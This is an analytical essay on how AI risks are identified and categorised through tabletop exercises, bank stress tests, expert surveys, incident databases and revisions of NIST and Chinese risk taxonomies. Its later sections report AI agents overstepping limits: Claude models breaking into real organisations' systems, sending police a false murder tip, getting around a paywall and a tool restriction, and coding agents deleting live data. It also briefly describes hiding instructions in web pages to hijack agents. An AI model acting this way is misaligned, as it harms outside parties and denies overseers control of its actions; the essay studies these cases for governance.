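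Microsoft and the AI data company Scale AI hosted the two exercises of 2024. CISA released its AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, seven months after the first exercise, which is much faster than NIST's revision of its framework. CISA credits the exercises with helping to refine the playbook, though not with exposing a particular error that it then corrected. This still documents a link between an exercise and official guidance, which RAND's reports do not. CISA also promised to update the playbook regularly, but McCray, Oye and Petersen found that such promises have a poor record in US regulation.

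### Cabinets, officials and race games

Other governments have since held similar exercises for senior people. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI and national security with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls for immediate government action on the most challenging scenarios, partly on the grounds that they are becoming more plausible. The paper describes its findings as preliminary, and a day of discussion adds little evidence that a scenario is likely.

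RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran exercises in the Day After format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers therefore had to respond to a crisis while sharing responsibility for its source, a position in which few written scenarios put their readers.

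The European organisers based the exercise on the International AI Safety Report 2026, which drew on the OECD's scenarios. Agreement between the exercise and those scenarios is therefore not independent support for either.

Intelligence Rising is a strategy game about the race to build advanced AI, which its designers began developing in 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) gives it two purposes: to explore plausible AI futures and to make players aware of catastrophic and existential risks. These purposes can conflict, because designers who want to raise awareness have a reason to make games that end without a catastrophe rare, even though such endings are acceptable results when exploring possible futures. The paper also relies on structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. They know the game best, but they are judging their own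 work and have no record of how the same players would have behaved under different rules.

### What a game can show

The players in these exercises are not a representative sample of any group. For Robot Insurgency, RAND began with offices that deal with AI policy, then added agencies with national security duties, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by invitees or by its own experts. People who think the subject is overblown were less likely to be invited and had less reason to accept. In Smith and colleagues' table of participants, current or former government principals and staff filled only 17 of the 50 places. Analysts filled the rest, and in one run nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

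The group of 11 officials and the group of mostly junior analysts both argued about attribution and failed to find a way to shut systems down, so these findings do not seem to depend much on rank.

They may depend on the script, though. The designers withheld the attacker's identity and listed uncertainty about it among the decisions for the first turn, so it is unsurprising that all four groups wanted better attribution. Similarly, people who have just spent two hours on a pandemic exercise will probably rank disease surveillance highly. Robot Insurgency features loss of control because many people describe the potential harm as very large, but it acknowledges that nobody knows how control would be lost. The four groups faced a rogue AI because RAND had written one into the story, so running the exercise with more groups would provide no more evidence of how likely one is. Players may forget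 this. The experiments on detailed stories give good reason to expect that people will think a rogue AI more probable after spending an afternoon fighting one.

The setting also makes decisions too easy. Players can ask for electromagnetic pulse weapons or a national system of off switches without having to find the money or face lawsuits. Most of the results are hard to check. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* counts "hundreds" of simulations, but the three American after-action reports cover 20 runs in total. Outsiders cannot tell whether the organisers chose to write up the liveliest storylines.

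Rich Girven, a researcher on RAND's programme, writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness": to find out which decisions, capabilities and plans a government might need. On this view, the exercise produces a list of gaps in authority and communication, and it doesn't matter much how the players were chosen. This is convincing when someone can check for a gap outside the exercise, for example by finding out whether the US government has an up-to-date list of the robots connected to its power network, or whether any official has the legal power to order a data centre offline. One alert player is enough to raise such questions, and a lawyer or an engineer can settle them in a few weeks.

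The reply is much weaker as a defence of rankings. To decide whether to fund off switches before disease surveillance, a government needs to know how likely each danger is and how much each measure would help, and a game provides neither. Girven also describes the runs as a growing body of evidence about how people reason under deep uncertainty. This claim about human behaviour is open to the usual objections about who took part, what the designers told them and how many runs remain unpublished. RAND's plan to vary the capabilities available to players would help, especially if RAND assigned groups at random and published every run.

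### What an AI stress test would measure

Financial regulators, by contrast, were testing banks against hypothetical crises long before AI agents became a concern. In a traditional stress test, the regulator describes a severe recession and each bank calculates its losses. Suppose a bank has £50 billion of capital and £400 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12.5%. If it loses £14 billion in the scenario and its risk-weighted assets stay the same, the ratio falls to 9%. A tabletop exercise usually ends in a discussion, but a stress test gives the regulator a figure to compare with the minimum it has set.

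AI could harm the financial system in several ways, and each needs a different measurement:

| Shock | What the regulator would measure | Work at the Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps attackers, or an AI or cloud supplier fails | How long payments and other services stop, and how fast firms restore them | An operational test with a frontier AI scenario in 2027 |
| AI companies lose much of their market value | Losses, and how much less credit reaches the economy | Part of a current exercise on private markets |
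| AI succeeds and displaces workers and businesses | Defaults on household and company loans | Scenario analysis |
| AI agents that trade in markets react alike | How much they deepen a fall in prices | Simulations with regulators abroad |

AI disappoints investors in the second shock but works extremely well in the third, so a bank that has lent heavily to data centres might survive the third and fail in the second. A single "AI scenario" would therefore miss much of the risk. Regulators have long records of how borrowers behave in recessions, but none from an economy in which AI replaces a large share of office work. As a result, a precise capital ratio from a test of these shocks could look more reliable than it is.

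The operational tests are closest to the exercises that RAND and CISA run. Regulators test firms together because plans that work separately can fail when everyone uses them at once. For example, three banks might each use the same AI supplier to screen 2 million payments a day for fraud, and plan to switch to the same backup, which can handle 2.5 million a day. Each bank would pass a test on its own. But if the main supplier fails, the three banks together need 6 million checks a day, so 3.5 million payments are stuck by the end of the first day.

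The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes tests in which firms model the effects of a disruption, provide data and attend workshops on how they would respond. The results of a 2022 test, in which corrupted data disrupted a retail payments scheme, led the Bank's Financial Policy Committee to revise its "impact tolerance" for payments, the level of disruption it considers acceptable. In the findings of the 2024 test, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, confirmed how its fairness principle applies when a firm gives priority to transactions that matter for financial stability. Having to settle that question during a real outage would delay a bank's response. Neither test was about AI, but they are better evidence for the defenders' argument than anything in the AI exercises so far.

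Participation is voluntary, however. The Bank invites the most important firms in rotation, and a firm that suspects it would do badly can decline.

### What MPs asked for and what followed

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's inquiry *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) examined whether regulators were doing enough about AI. The committee called on the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks. It also called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of the year, which would bring them under financial regulators' oversight.

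In March, before the Bank of England replied to MPs' report on AI in financial services, Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported that the Bank planned to war-game large job losses and business failures, and would consider adding the results to its tests of banks. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) gave the formal reply in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She rejected the MPs' description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see" and agreed that stress tests were valuable. The letter described scenario analysis already under way, work to add AI to cyber and operational tests, and research on whether trading agents might herd, but it did not commit the Bank to a separate AI stress test. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had also published two scenarios of attackers using new AI tools, for firms to test themselves against.

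The Committee published the replies from the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury on 16 April (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Its chair, Meg Hillier, told reporters that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but criticised the Treasury's "apparent inertia" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Treasury had still not designated any supplier, though a minister expected the first decisions by the end of the year.

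In April, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but warned that this could change quickly. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat, partly because of more sophisticated AI agents and open-weight models. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that 88% of firms responding to a survey by the Bank and the FCA expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. It also reports that the Bank decided to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 operational test.

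That decision partly answers the MPs' request, because the test covers cyberattacks and disrupted services but not the market shocks they had asked about. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, but that nothing had been decided. The current exercise on private markets includes a fall in AI valuations, but only as part of a wider global recession, so the effect of AI will be hard to separate from everything else.

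Most of the FCA's public steps have been joint. It ran the survey with the Bank, and the regulators are consulting until February 2027 on cyber risk guidance that explains existing rules without adding new ones. The authorities also planned an exercise for December 2026 on how they would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at once. This exercise comes closest to addressing who would act and with what powers, and it tests the regulators rather than the firms they supervise.

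The 2027 test, on frontier AI, will take longer. The Bank launched its 2026 test, on the failure of a cloud provider, in April and will publish the findings in summer 2027. On the same timetable, the frontier AI findings would appear in summer 2028, about two and a half years after the MPs asked for them. At METR's long-run rate, AI systems' time horizons would double four or five times over that period.

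## Expert surveys and incident records as sources of new risk categories

Drafters have two main ways to find risks that might deserve an exercise, a stress test or a category in a taxonomy. They can ask experts what they expect, or they can look at records of what has already gone wrong.

### The OECD's survey of its own experts

The OECD announced an Expert Group on AI Futures in July 2023. Its staff drew up a list of possible developments from research, earlier meetings and members' suggestions, and the members checked it. The final list had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 policy solutions. From August 2023, the OECD asked members to score each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for actionability.

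Importance combined the size of an item's effects with their probability. Actionability meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve over the next 10 to 20 years if they had the political will. Staff plotted the items on a grid. They labelled items that scored high on both scales "policy opportunities", and important items with low actionability "heightened attention needed". They also calculated the variance of each item's scores as a measure of disagreement.

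The variance is useful because an average can hide disagreement among experts. Suppose ten experts all rate one risk 6 for importance, while five rate another risk 2 and five rate it 10. Both risks average 6, but the variance is 0 for the first and 16 for the second. A score of 10 meant "the most important issue" for governments, so a drafter should want to know why half the panel chose it.

The OECD's first use of the results favoured risks that governments could manage. To describe desirable and undesirable futures, staff took the top fifth of items by importance and kept only those in the upper half for actionability. This would have excluded a risk that scored 9 for importance and 3 for actionability, and long-term risks seem especially likely to score that way. Members asked the OECD to make clear that low actionability did not mean low priority. Some also thought the group was biased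 towards what it already knew. Risks had scored somewhat higher than benefits, and AI safety, which people find easy to grasp, had scored well.

By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members, and the list had shrunk to 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options. The OECD's summary of that month's meeting records a dispute over artificial general intelligence. Some members wanted a separate programme of work on it because a few experts and company leaders expected it by 2027 or sooner. Others thought it already received too much attention, partly because large technology companies use it to attract funding. Members also disagreed about loss of control, and the chairs suggested the group could explain the different sides of that debate to policymakers.

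The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (November 2024) cut the list to ten risks, ten benefits and ten policy priorities. Loss of control is not listed as a separate risk. The closest is misaligned objectives, which the OECD's post about the report says could have catastrophic consequences. The same post describes all ten risks as "present today", so this study of the future produced a list of current risks that may get worse. Such a list helps governments set priorities, but most drafters could have identified risks like cyberattacks and disinformation without a panel of experts.

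### A Delphi study of 24 risks

The Delphi method deals with disagreement more systematically. Experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. After each round, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons for them, without names, and the experts may revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others. The written reasons also reveal when experts disagree only because they read a definition differently.

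Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the next five years. They did so once on the assumption that nobody would add new safeguards against AI risks, and again on the assumption that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. These were the five most severe risks:

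| Risk | Mean severity without new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards (95% confidence interval) | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
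| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order of these five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. Rankings also depend on the question. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth of the 24 risks when the researchers asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns, but 20th by severity.

The probabilities need even more care. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates as if the risks were independent, because they did not ask about the joint probability and catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Assuming independence would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The unpacking effect is another reason for caution, since it suggests that 24 separate estimates will be too high in total.

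"Catastrophic" also covers a wide range. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy. A type of fraud that cost $20 billion a year would reach the financial threshold in five years without killing anyone. The researchers first set that threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cost more than that every year. This left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion now falls between "severe" and "catastrophic".

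The panel was also skewed. People could nominate themselves, and those most worried about AI were probably the most eager to take part. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters for each risk ranged from 34 to 163. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths.

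The results are more useful for deciding who should act. The experts held governments and developers of general-purpose AI mainly responsible for almost every risk, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable. This is a problem for guidance aimed at organisations that buy AI, because they may have little power over the risks it lists. The study tested for consensus on these questions but not on severity. On severity, the experts differed most about the chance of catastrophe, and they disagreed more about risks such as misalignment and power centralisation, which have no past frequency on which to base an estimate.

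For a drafter looking for new categories, the survey's main weakness is that the researchers fixed the 24 risks in advance, so the panel could rank them but not add to them. A new kind of risk can also score low just because the scale was designed for older kinds. One of the 24 was harm to AI systems themselves, and none of the ten areas of harm in the scoring guide covered AI as a victim. Experts gave this risk low scores, but their comments showed that many were unsure what the question meant, and the researchers left it out of their main charts.

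### The list behind the study

The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that Peter Slattery and colleagues compile from other people's taxonomies. The first version, in 2024, collected 777 risks from 43 documents and sorted them into 23 categories. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the version in the Delphi study has 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. That version adds only one category, multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact.

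The number of recorded risks more than doubled while the list of categories hardly grew. This may be good, because broad categories can absorb new examples without forcing every user to revise a crosswalk. But the coders put each risk into the single category that fits it best, so almost any risk will fit somewhere. The repository also collects only what other authors have already written down. Drafters can use it to find a risk that their list lacks and 30 others include, but not a risk that nobody has described.

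### How an incident becomes a record

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit organisation, numbers each incident and groups news reports under it. Its editors record the date, the alleged developer and user of the system, and who suffered harm. An entry can describe one mistake or a long campaign. The database's *Claude* page, which covers incidents involving that family of models, lists 16 reports under incident 1627, in which a model reportedly broke into a real company's systems during a security test.

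The OECD runs its own monitor, which relies much more on software to find news stories. It distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system leads to harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is a typical entry. Its summary, written by an AI, describes how a coding agent misread a routine task and caused a 30-hour outage at a rental software company. The entry also gives the reason for the monitor's label, which is direct harm to the company and its customers.

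The hazard label lets the monitor include dangers before anyone is hurt, but it also makes the total harder to interpret. Another entry, the OECD's *Anthropic's AI Model Claude Mythos Raises Security Concerns and Reveals Emotional Mechanisms* (2026), began with news about what a model could do, including finding and exploiting software flaws by itself. A total that includes both this entry and the one about the deleted database counts a capability and an accident as the same kind of event.

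Records from different countries are easier to combine if they contain the same information. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, such as the type of harm, the people affected and the task the system was performing. Governments can adopt it and add their own requirements. Analysts can then search for incidents that match a combination of criteria, such as agents damaging property without a malicious user, even if no taxonomy includes that category.

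The EU's AI Act now requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report incidents. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The Californian definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so these rules should improve information about the gravest events but will leave out many of the smaller ones that might have given warning.

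Coding is the last step, and software now does much of it. The AI Incident Database uses an AI model to assign some entries to MIT's categories. The model put incident 1499, which concerns a law firm's court filings, under false or misleading information. The entry still describes MIT's taxonomy as having 23 subdomains, so the coding may not yet cover multi-agent risks, and analysts can receive new records sorted into old categories.

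MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check on this kind of coding. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the original reports, classified each incident separately and then resolved their disagreements. The team compared the agreed classifications with those of eight AI models. This is a sensible test of whether a model can follow the coding instructions, but not of whether the news reports were right, because the reviewers were told to ignore everything else they knew about the incident.

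### What the counts leave out

The AI Incident Database numbers its entries in order, so its regular roundups show how fast it grows. The first two ranges below come from Atherton (2025), *AI Incident Roundup*, and Atherton (2026), *AI Incident Roundup*. The third is the gap between the second range and the last, which comes from the database's summer roundup.

| Period | Incident numbers | New incidents |
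|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |

The AI Incident Database gained 466 entries in a year, with 47% more in the last quarter than in the first. The increase may reflect more harm from AI, closer attention from journalists, or editors working through a backlog. The database numbers incidents in the order they are entered, not the order they happened. For example, Incident 1672, in which a coding agent reportedly wiped a live table of users, happened on 13 July 2026, but its number is well above the range for that month.

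Much of what enters incident records depends on press coverage. A famous company's chatbot can make the news with an odd remark, while a benefits office that wrongly rejects 200 claims may never appear in the records because the claimants don't know that software was involved. Records are also biased by language. The OECD's monitor started with news in English, so a drafter in Jakarta or Lagos who relied on it would see mostly other countries' problems.

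The records also don't show how often people used AI without an incident. If reported incidents double while use grows fourfold, the risk per use has halved, but an official who sees only the incidents would conclude that it had risen. So incident counts can't show which category is most dangerous or whether a rule has worked. The records are much better at showing that a type of event is possible.

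Developers have records that outsiders lack, but even these are hard to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January 2026, which was discovered in August while staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

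Dividing four by 481 million would not measure the risk, because most of those transcripts came from settings in which the model could not have reached an outside system. But the episode does show that an incident can go unnoticed in a developer's own files for seven months, during which no newspaper could have reported it.

### Where the October 2026 incidents fit

Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on 9 October 2026. The report groups the actions into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to escape limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request.

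In the best-known case, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police website in July, while it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the message marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later.

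The table places the four kinds of action in three taxonomies: NIST's list of generative AI risks, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 from 2025, and the MIT repository. The placements are an original analysis, and none of the organisations involved has endorsed them.

| Action | NIST's list | China's Framework 2.0 | MIT repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on a server | Information security | Cyberattacks | Dangerous capabilities or misalignment |
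| Sent police a false tip | Confabulation or information integrity | False content | False or misleading information |
| Reached protected data | Information security | Cyberattacks | Misalignment |
| Escaped limits on its own tool | No clear place | Loss of control, in a very mild form | Misalignment |

Almost every action fits a category, but several fit badly. Categories for cyberattacks are generally defined around a person who wants to attack someone. The definitions that accompany MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* place cyberattacks in the domain of malicious actors, but nobody at Anthropic wanted to enter the server. MIT's category for AI security vulnerabilities covers weaknesses in AI systems, and here the weakness was in someone else's software. The dangerous capabilities category does allow for accidents and misaligned systems, but its definition is about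 mass harm.

The false tip is the hardest to classify, because MIT defines false information by the inaccurate beliefs it produces, and nobody believed this message. The same sentences would have been harmless in a chat with a tester, but the model sent them to the police, who might have spent days investigating them.

The tip is also hard to classify as misalignment. Anthropic describes most of the actions in its report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task, but in this case there may have been no restriction to work around. The model was told not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's admission that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Much of the fault therefore lay with the people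 who set up the test, though a sensible human tester would not have needed a rule against submitting the form.

All four kinds of action also took place during a developer's tests or internal work. Risk guidance usually treats testing as a safeguard, so an organisation that checks its product against a list of risks could easily overlook harm from the testing itself.

A drafter might add a category such as "unauthorised action on outside systems" for cases in which an AI agent enters or changes a system without its owner's permission, during testing or normal use. This would cover the cases involving the server and the protected data, but not the one involving link-shortening services, where Claude broke its developer's rule rather than an outsider's. The police site is a borderline case because it invites tips from the public. The definition would have to refer to actions the owner would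 not accept, so applying it would require judging what owners want.

A reasonable argument against adding the category is that every extra heading makes the list harder to use. Drafters could instead use separate fields to record who acted, what the system did, which rule it broke and who was harmed, much as in the OECD's reporting framework. The same event could then appear in several searches, and nobody would have to classify the false tip as mainly a falsehood or mainly an action.

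That works well for a database, but organisations that follow guidance need an action under each heading. Similar events involving other users and another developer also suggest that the problem is not limited to one company. The coding agents in the OECD's April entry and in incident 1672 both destroyed live data while doing routine work, and they ran on models from different companies. The AI Incident Database's summer roundup already has a group for AI agents that act on accounts, infrastructure or money. The case for a new heading is therefore fairly strong. Actions under it could include keeping tests off the live internet and setting a deadline for telling the owners of affected systems.

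### Harms that must not happen once

The October incidents suggest how the two sources can work together. Experts had put misaligned objectives on the OECD's list in 2024, two years before Claude got around a paywall. They had identified the general risk but not the details, and none of the OECD's ten headings would have led an official to worry about a police tip form. The incidents supplied the details drafters need to write an instruction that someone can follow. Waiting for an incident did little damage in this case because the harm was small.

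Waiting is not acceptable for a harm that could kill millions of people, and a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a catastrophe had the same 26% chance of happening every year, ten years would still pass without one about 5% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. By the usual statistical standard, a clean decade therefore can't rule out a danger that large. The chance is also unlikely to stay the same when the systems change every few months, so the early years provide little evidence about the later ones.

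Expert surveys can put such a harm on the list, but they can't supply a reliable probability for it, as the Delphi panel's figures show. A drafter using a survey for long-term risks should probably ignore the averages and read the experts' reasons, starting with the risks they disagree on most. A mechanism that one expert explains clearly may deserve a category even if the other 60 scored it low, provided outsiders can check the steps.

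Deliberate tests can fill part of the gap between what experts expect and what incident records show, because the tester knows how many times nothing went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. This estimate applies only to a model with its cyber safeguards switched off, but an incident database could not have provided it.

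The same test also became an incident, because the Institute had deliberately left internet access on. Testers looking for early signs of a catastrophic risk have to make sure they don't cause the first case. The Institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

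## What changed between versions of government risk taxonomies

Successive versions of a document show when its drafters acted on test results and incidents, and occasionally why. The United States and China have the most useful records. NIST did not revise its main framework for almost four years but published additions to it, while a Chinese standards committee has issued a complete new framework every September since 2024.

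### A framework without a list of risks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, from January 2023, describes seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. It also sets out four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), but it has no numbered list of AI risks.

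Suppose a town council buys a chatbot to answer questions about housing. To govern it, the council decides who is responsible for it and keeps that arrangement in place while the chatbot is in use. To map the risks, staff work out who will rely on the answers and how a wrong answer could harm a tenant. They measure the risks by checking a sample of answers, and manage them by deciding whether to fix the faults, restrict the chatbot or switch it off.

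These steps have aged well because none of them depends on what AI could do in 2023. The graphic NIST published with its draft of version 2.0 still shows the same four functions. The drawback is that a council could carry out all four conscientiously and still overlook a danger that a list would have included.

NIST has described the framework as a "living document" from the start and promised to review its content and usefulness regularly. It also promised a table recording the date and content of every change, and a formal review with outside comments by 2028. The draft of version 2.0 came well before that deadline. The first part of the version number changes only for a major revision and the second part for a minor one, so the number 2.0 marks the draft as a major revision.

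The executive summary of version 1.0 of NIST's framework says that AI risks can be long-term, improbable or systemic, but the framework does not name loss of control as a risk. It does recommend that organisations have a way to disengage or deactivate a system whose results don't match its intended use. An organisation could therefore follow this advice without considering whether a system might get around its off switch.

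### Twelve risks and a deliberate omission

NIST's list came in July 2024 with the Generative AI Profile, in which Autio, Schwartz and colleagues adapted the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. A profile, in NIST's vocabulary, applies the general framework to one technology or use. This one names 12 risks:

- **Weapons:** help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
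- **Confabulation:** false statements that a system presents with confidence.
- **Dangerous, violent or hateful content:** including incitement and encouragement of self-harm.
- **Data privacy:** leaks and misuse of personal data.
- **Environmental impacts:** mainly from the energy needed to train and run models.
- **Harmful bias or homogenization:** unfair results for some groups, or outputs that become too alike.
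- **Human-AI configuration:** people who trust a system too much or too little, or grow attached to it.
- **Information integrity:** false or misleading material on a large scale.
- **Information security:** easier cyberattacks, and new weaknesses in AI systems themselves.
- **Intellectual property:** copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets.
- **Obscene, degrading or abusive content:** including fake sexual images of real people.
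- **Value chain and component integration:** data, models or software from other suppliers that nobody has checked properly.

Autio and colleagues limited the profile's list to risks that already had empirical evidence, so they deliberately left out loss of control. They did not consider "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems, but they left room for later updates to add some.

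The choice is defensible in voluntary guidance. A hospital has few staff to spare for AI risk, and it will take a list less seriously if half the risks on it have never occurred. But evidence of a long-term risk often appears at the same time as the harm, so a strict rule of this kind often adds such risks only after the harm has begun.

Autio and colleagues also applied the rule unevenly. They included weapons even though they reported that early studies had found language models gave someone planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine. Presumably they thought the possible harm was too severe to leave out. The harm from loss of control could be at least as severe, and they could have treated it the same way, by giving it a category and noting how little evidence there was.

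### The instruction to remove three subjects

The White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The plan presented this as protecting free speech, and said that AI bought by the government should reflect objective truth rather than "social engineering agendas".

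The part about misinformation has a real argument behind it. There is no agreed test for what counts as misinformation, so a company that follows federal guidance cautiously might suppress lawful opinions. An elected government is also entitled to decide what its own advice covers.

The objection is that deleting a word does not remove the harm it describes. A fake recording of a mayor announcing that the polling stations have closed can still keep voters at home, whatever NIST calls it. An employer whose software rejects qualified applicants because of their race can still lose in court, because the plan did not change American discrimination law. The employer would have the same duty but less advice on how to meet it. The experts in the Delphi study, which began about six weeks after the plan came out, still placed false information among the five most severe risks.

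How much NIST would have to cut depends on how literally it reads the instruction. The executive summary of version 1.0 contains none of the three expressions, so an editor searching only for those words would leave it unchanged. But the summary does mention harm to "the planet", sustainability and "inequitable or undesirable outcomes". An editor removing the subjects themselves would have to rewrite those passages and might drop fairness from the seven characteristics. The body of the framework is more likely to need cuts, because one heading under Govern concerns diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce.

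Although the instruction names only the framework, a broad reading of it would affect the Generative AI Profile more, because information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias make up a quarter of the risks the profile lists.

NIST put a notice on its website, above the 2023 text, that a revised version was in progress. Meanwhile it kept adding profiles, and in January 2026 it held a workshop on a preliminary draft of one for cybersecurity, the Cyber AI Profile. NIST published the draft of version 2.0 on 9 December 2026, more than 16 months after the instruction, and is now taking public comments on it.

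### A taxonomy that follows the attacks

NIST published an edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (attacks on AI systems and the defences against them) at the start of 2024, replaced it in March 2025 and released a draft of the next edition in November 2026. The draft's document number includes the edition, ending in "e2026", so readers can expect another.

The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Most of the edits respond to technical change. The 2025 edition expanded the section on generative AI and covered agents and attacks through suppliers. The new draft concentrates on agents. For example, an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page so that an agent reading the page obeys it. That attack hardly warranted its own section when most systems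 couldn't open web pages or act on what they read.

Edits like these are easier to defend than a decision about whether a federal framework should discuss diversity, because anyone who doubts that a category belongs in the taxonomy can try the attack, while no experiment can settle the diversity question. It also helps that politicians have little stake in how NIST classifies hidden instructions.

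Because the taxonomy's subject is attacks, it is limited to cases with an attacker. When Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, nobody had attacked the models. A security team using only this taxonomy would have had no natural place to record what happened.

### China's first two editions

The Chinese framework comes from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists 26 risks in two classes. Half are inherent in the technology, such as biased training data and stolen models. The other half come from its use and include cyberattacks, weapons, propaganda and damage to the social order.

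The second edition followed in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) identify three areas where the second edition went further than the first. It discussed the dangers of open-weight models, which many Chinese developers release, including the danger that criminals will train malicious versions. It warned of a large fall in demand for traditional labour, whereas the first edition had referred vaguely to changing views on employment. It also covered catastrophic risks in more depth, including terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

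Risks described in more detail did not always get better remedies. The proposed countermeasure for flaws that spread from open models to the systems built on them was to strengthen the assessment of such flaws, which Sheehan and Singer reasonably call unsatisfying.

The most visible change was a third class, derivative risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, written for European standards bodies, describes these as the wider effects of large-scale use on society and the environment, such as lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies, amplified bias and harm to education. Some of these risks were new, but the first edition already included discrimination and disruption to the social order under the heading of ethics. The total number of risks rose only from 26 to what Sheehan and Singer count as nearly 30, so TC260 added less than the change in headings suggests.

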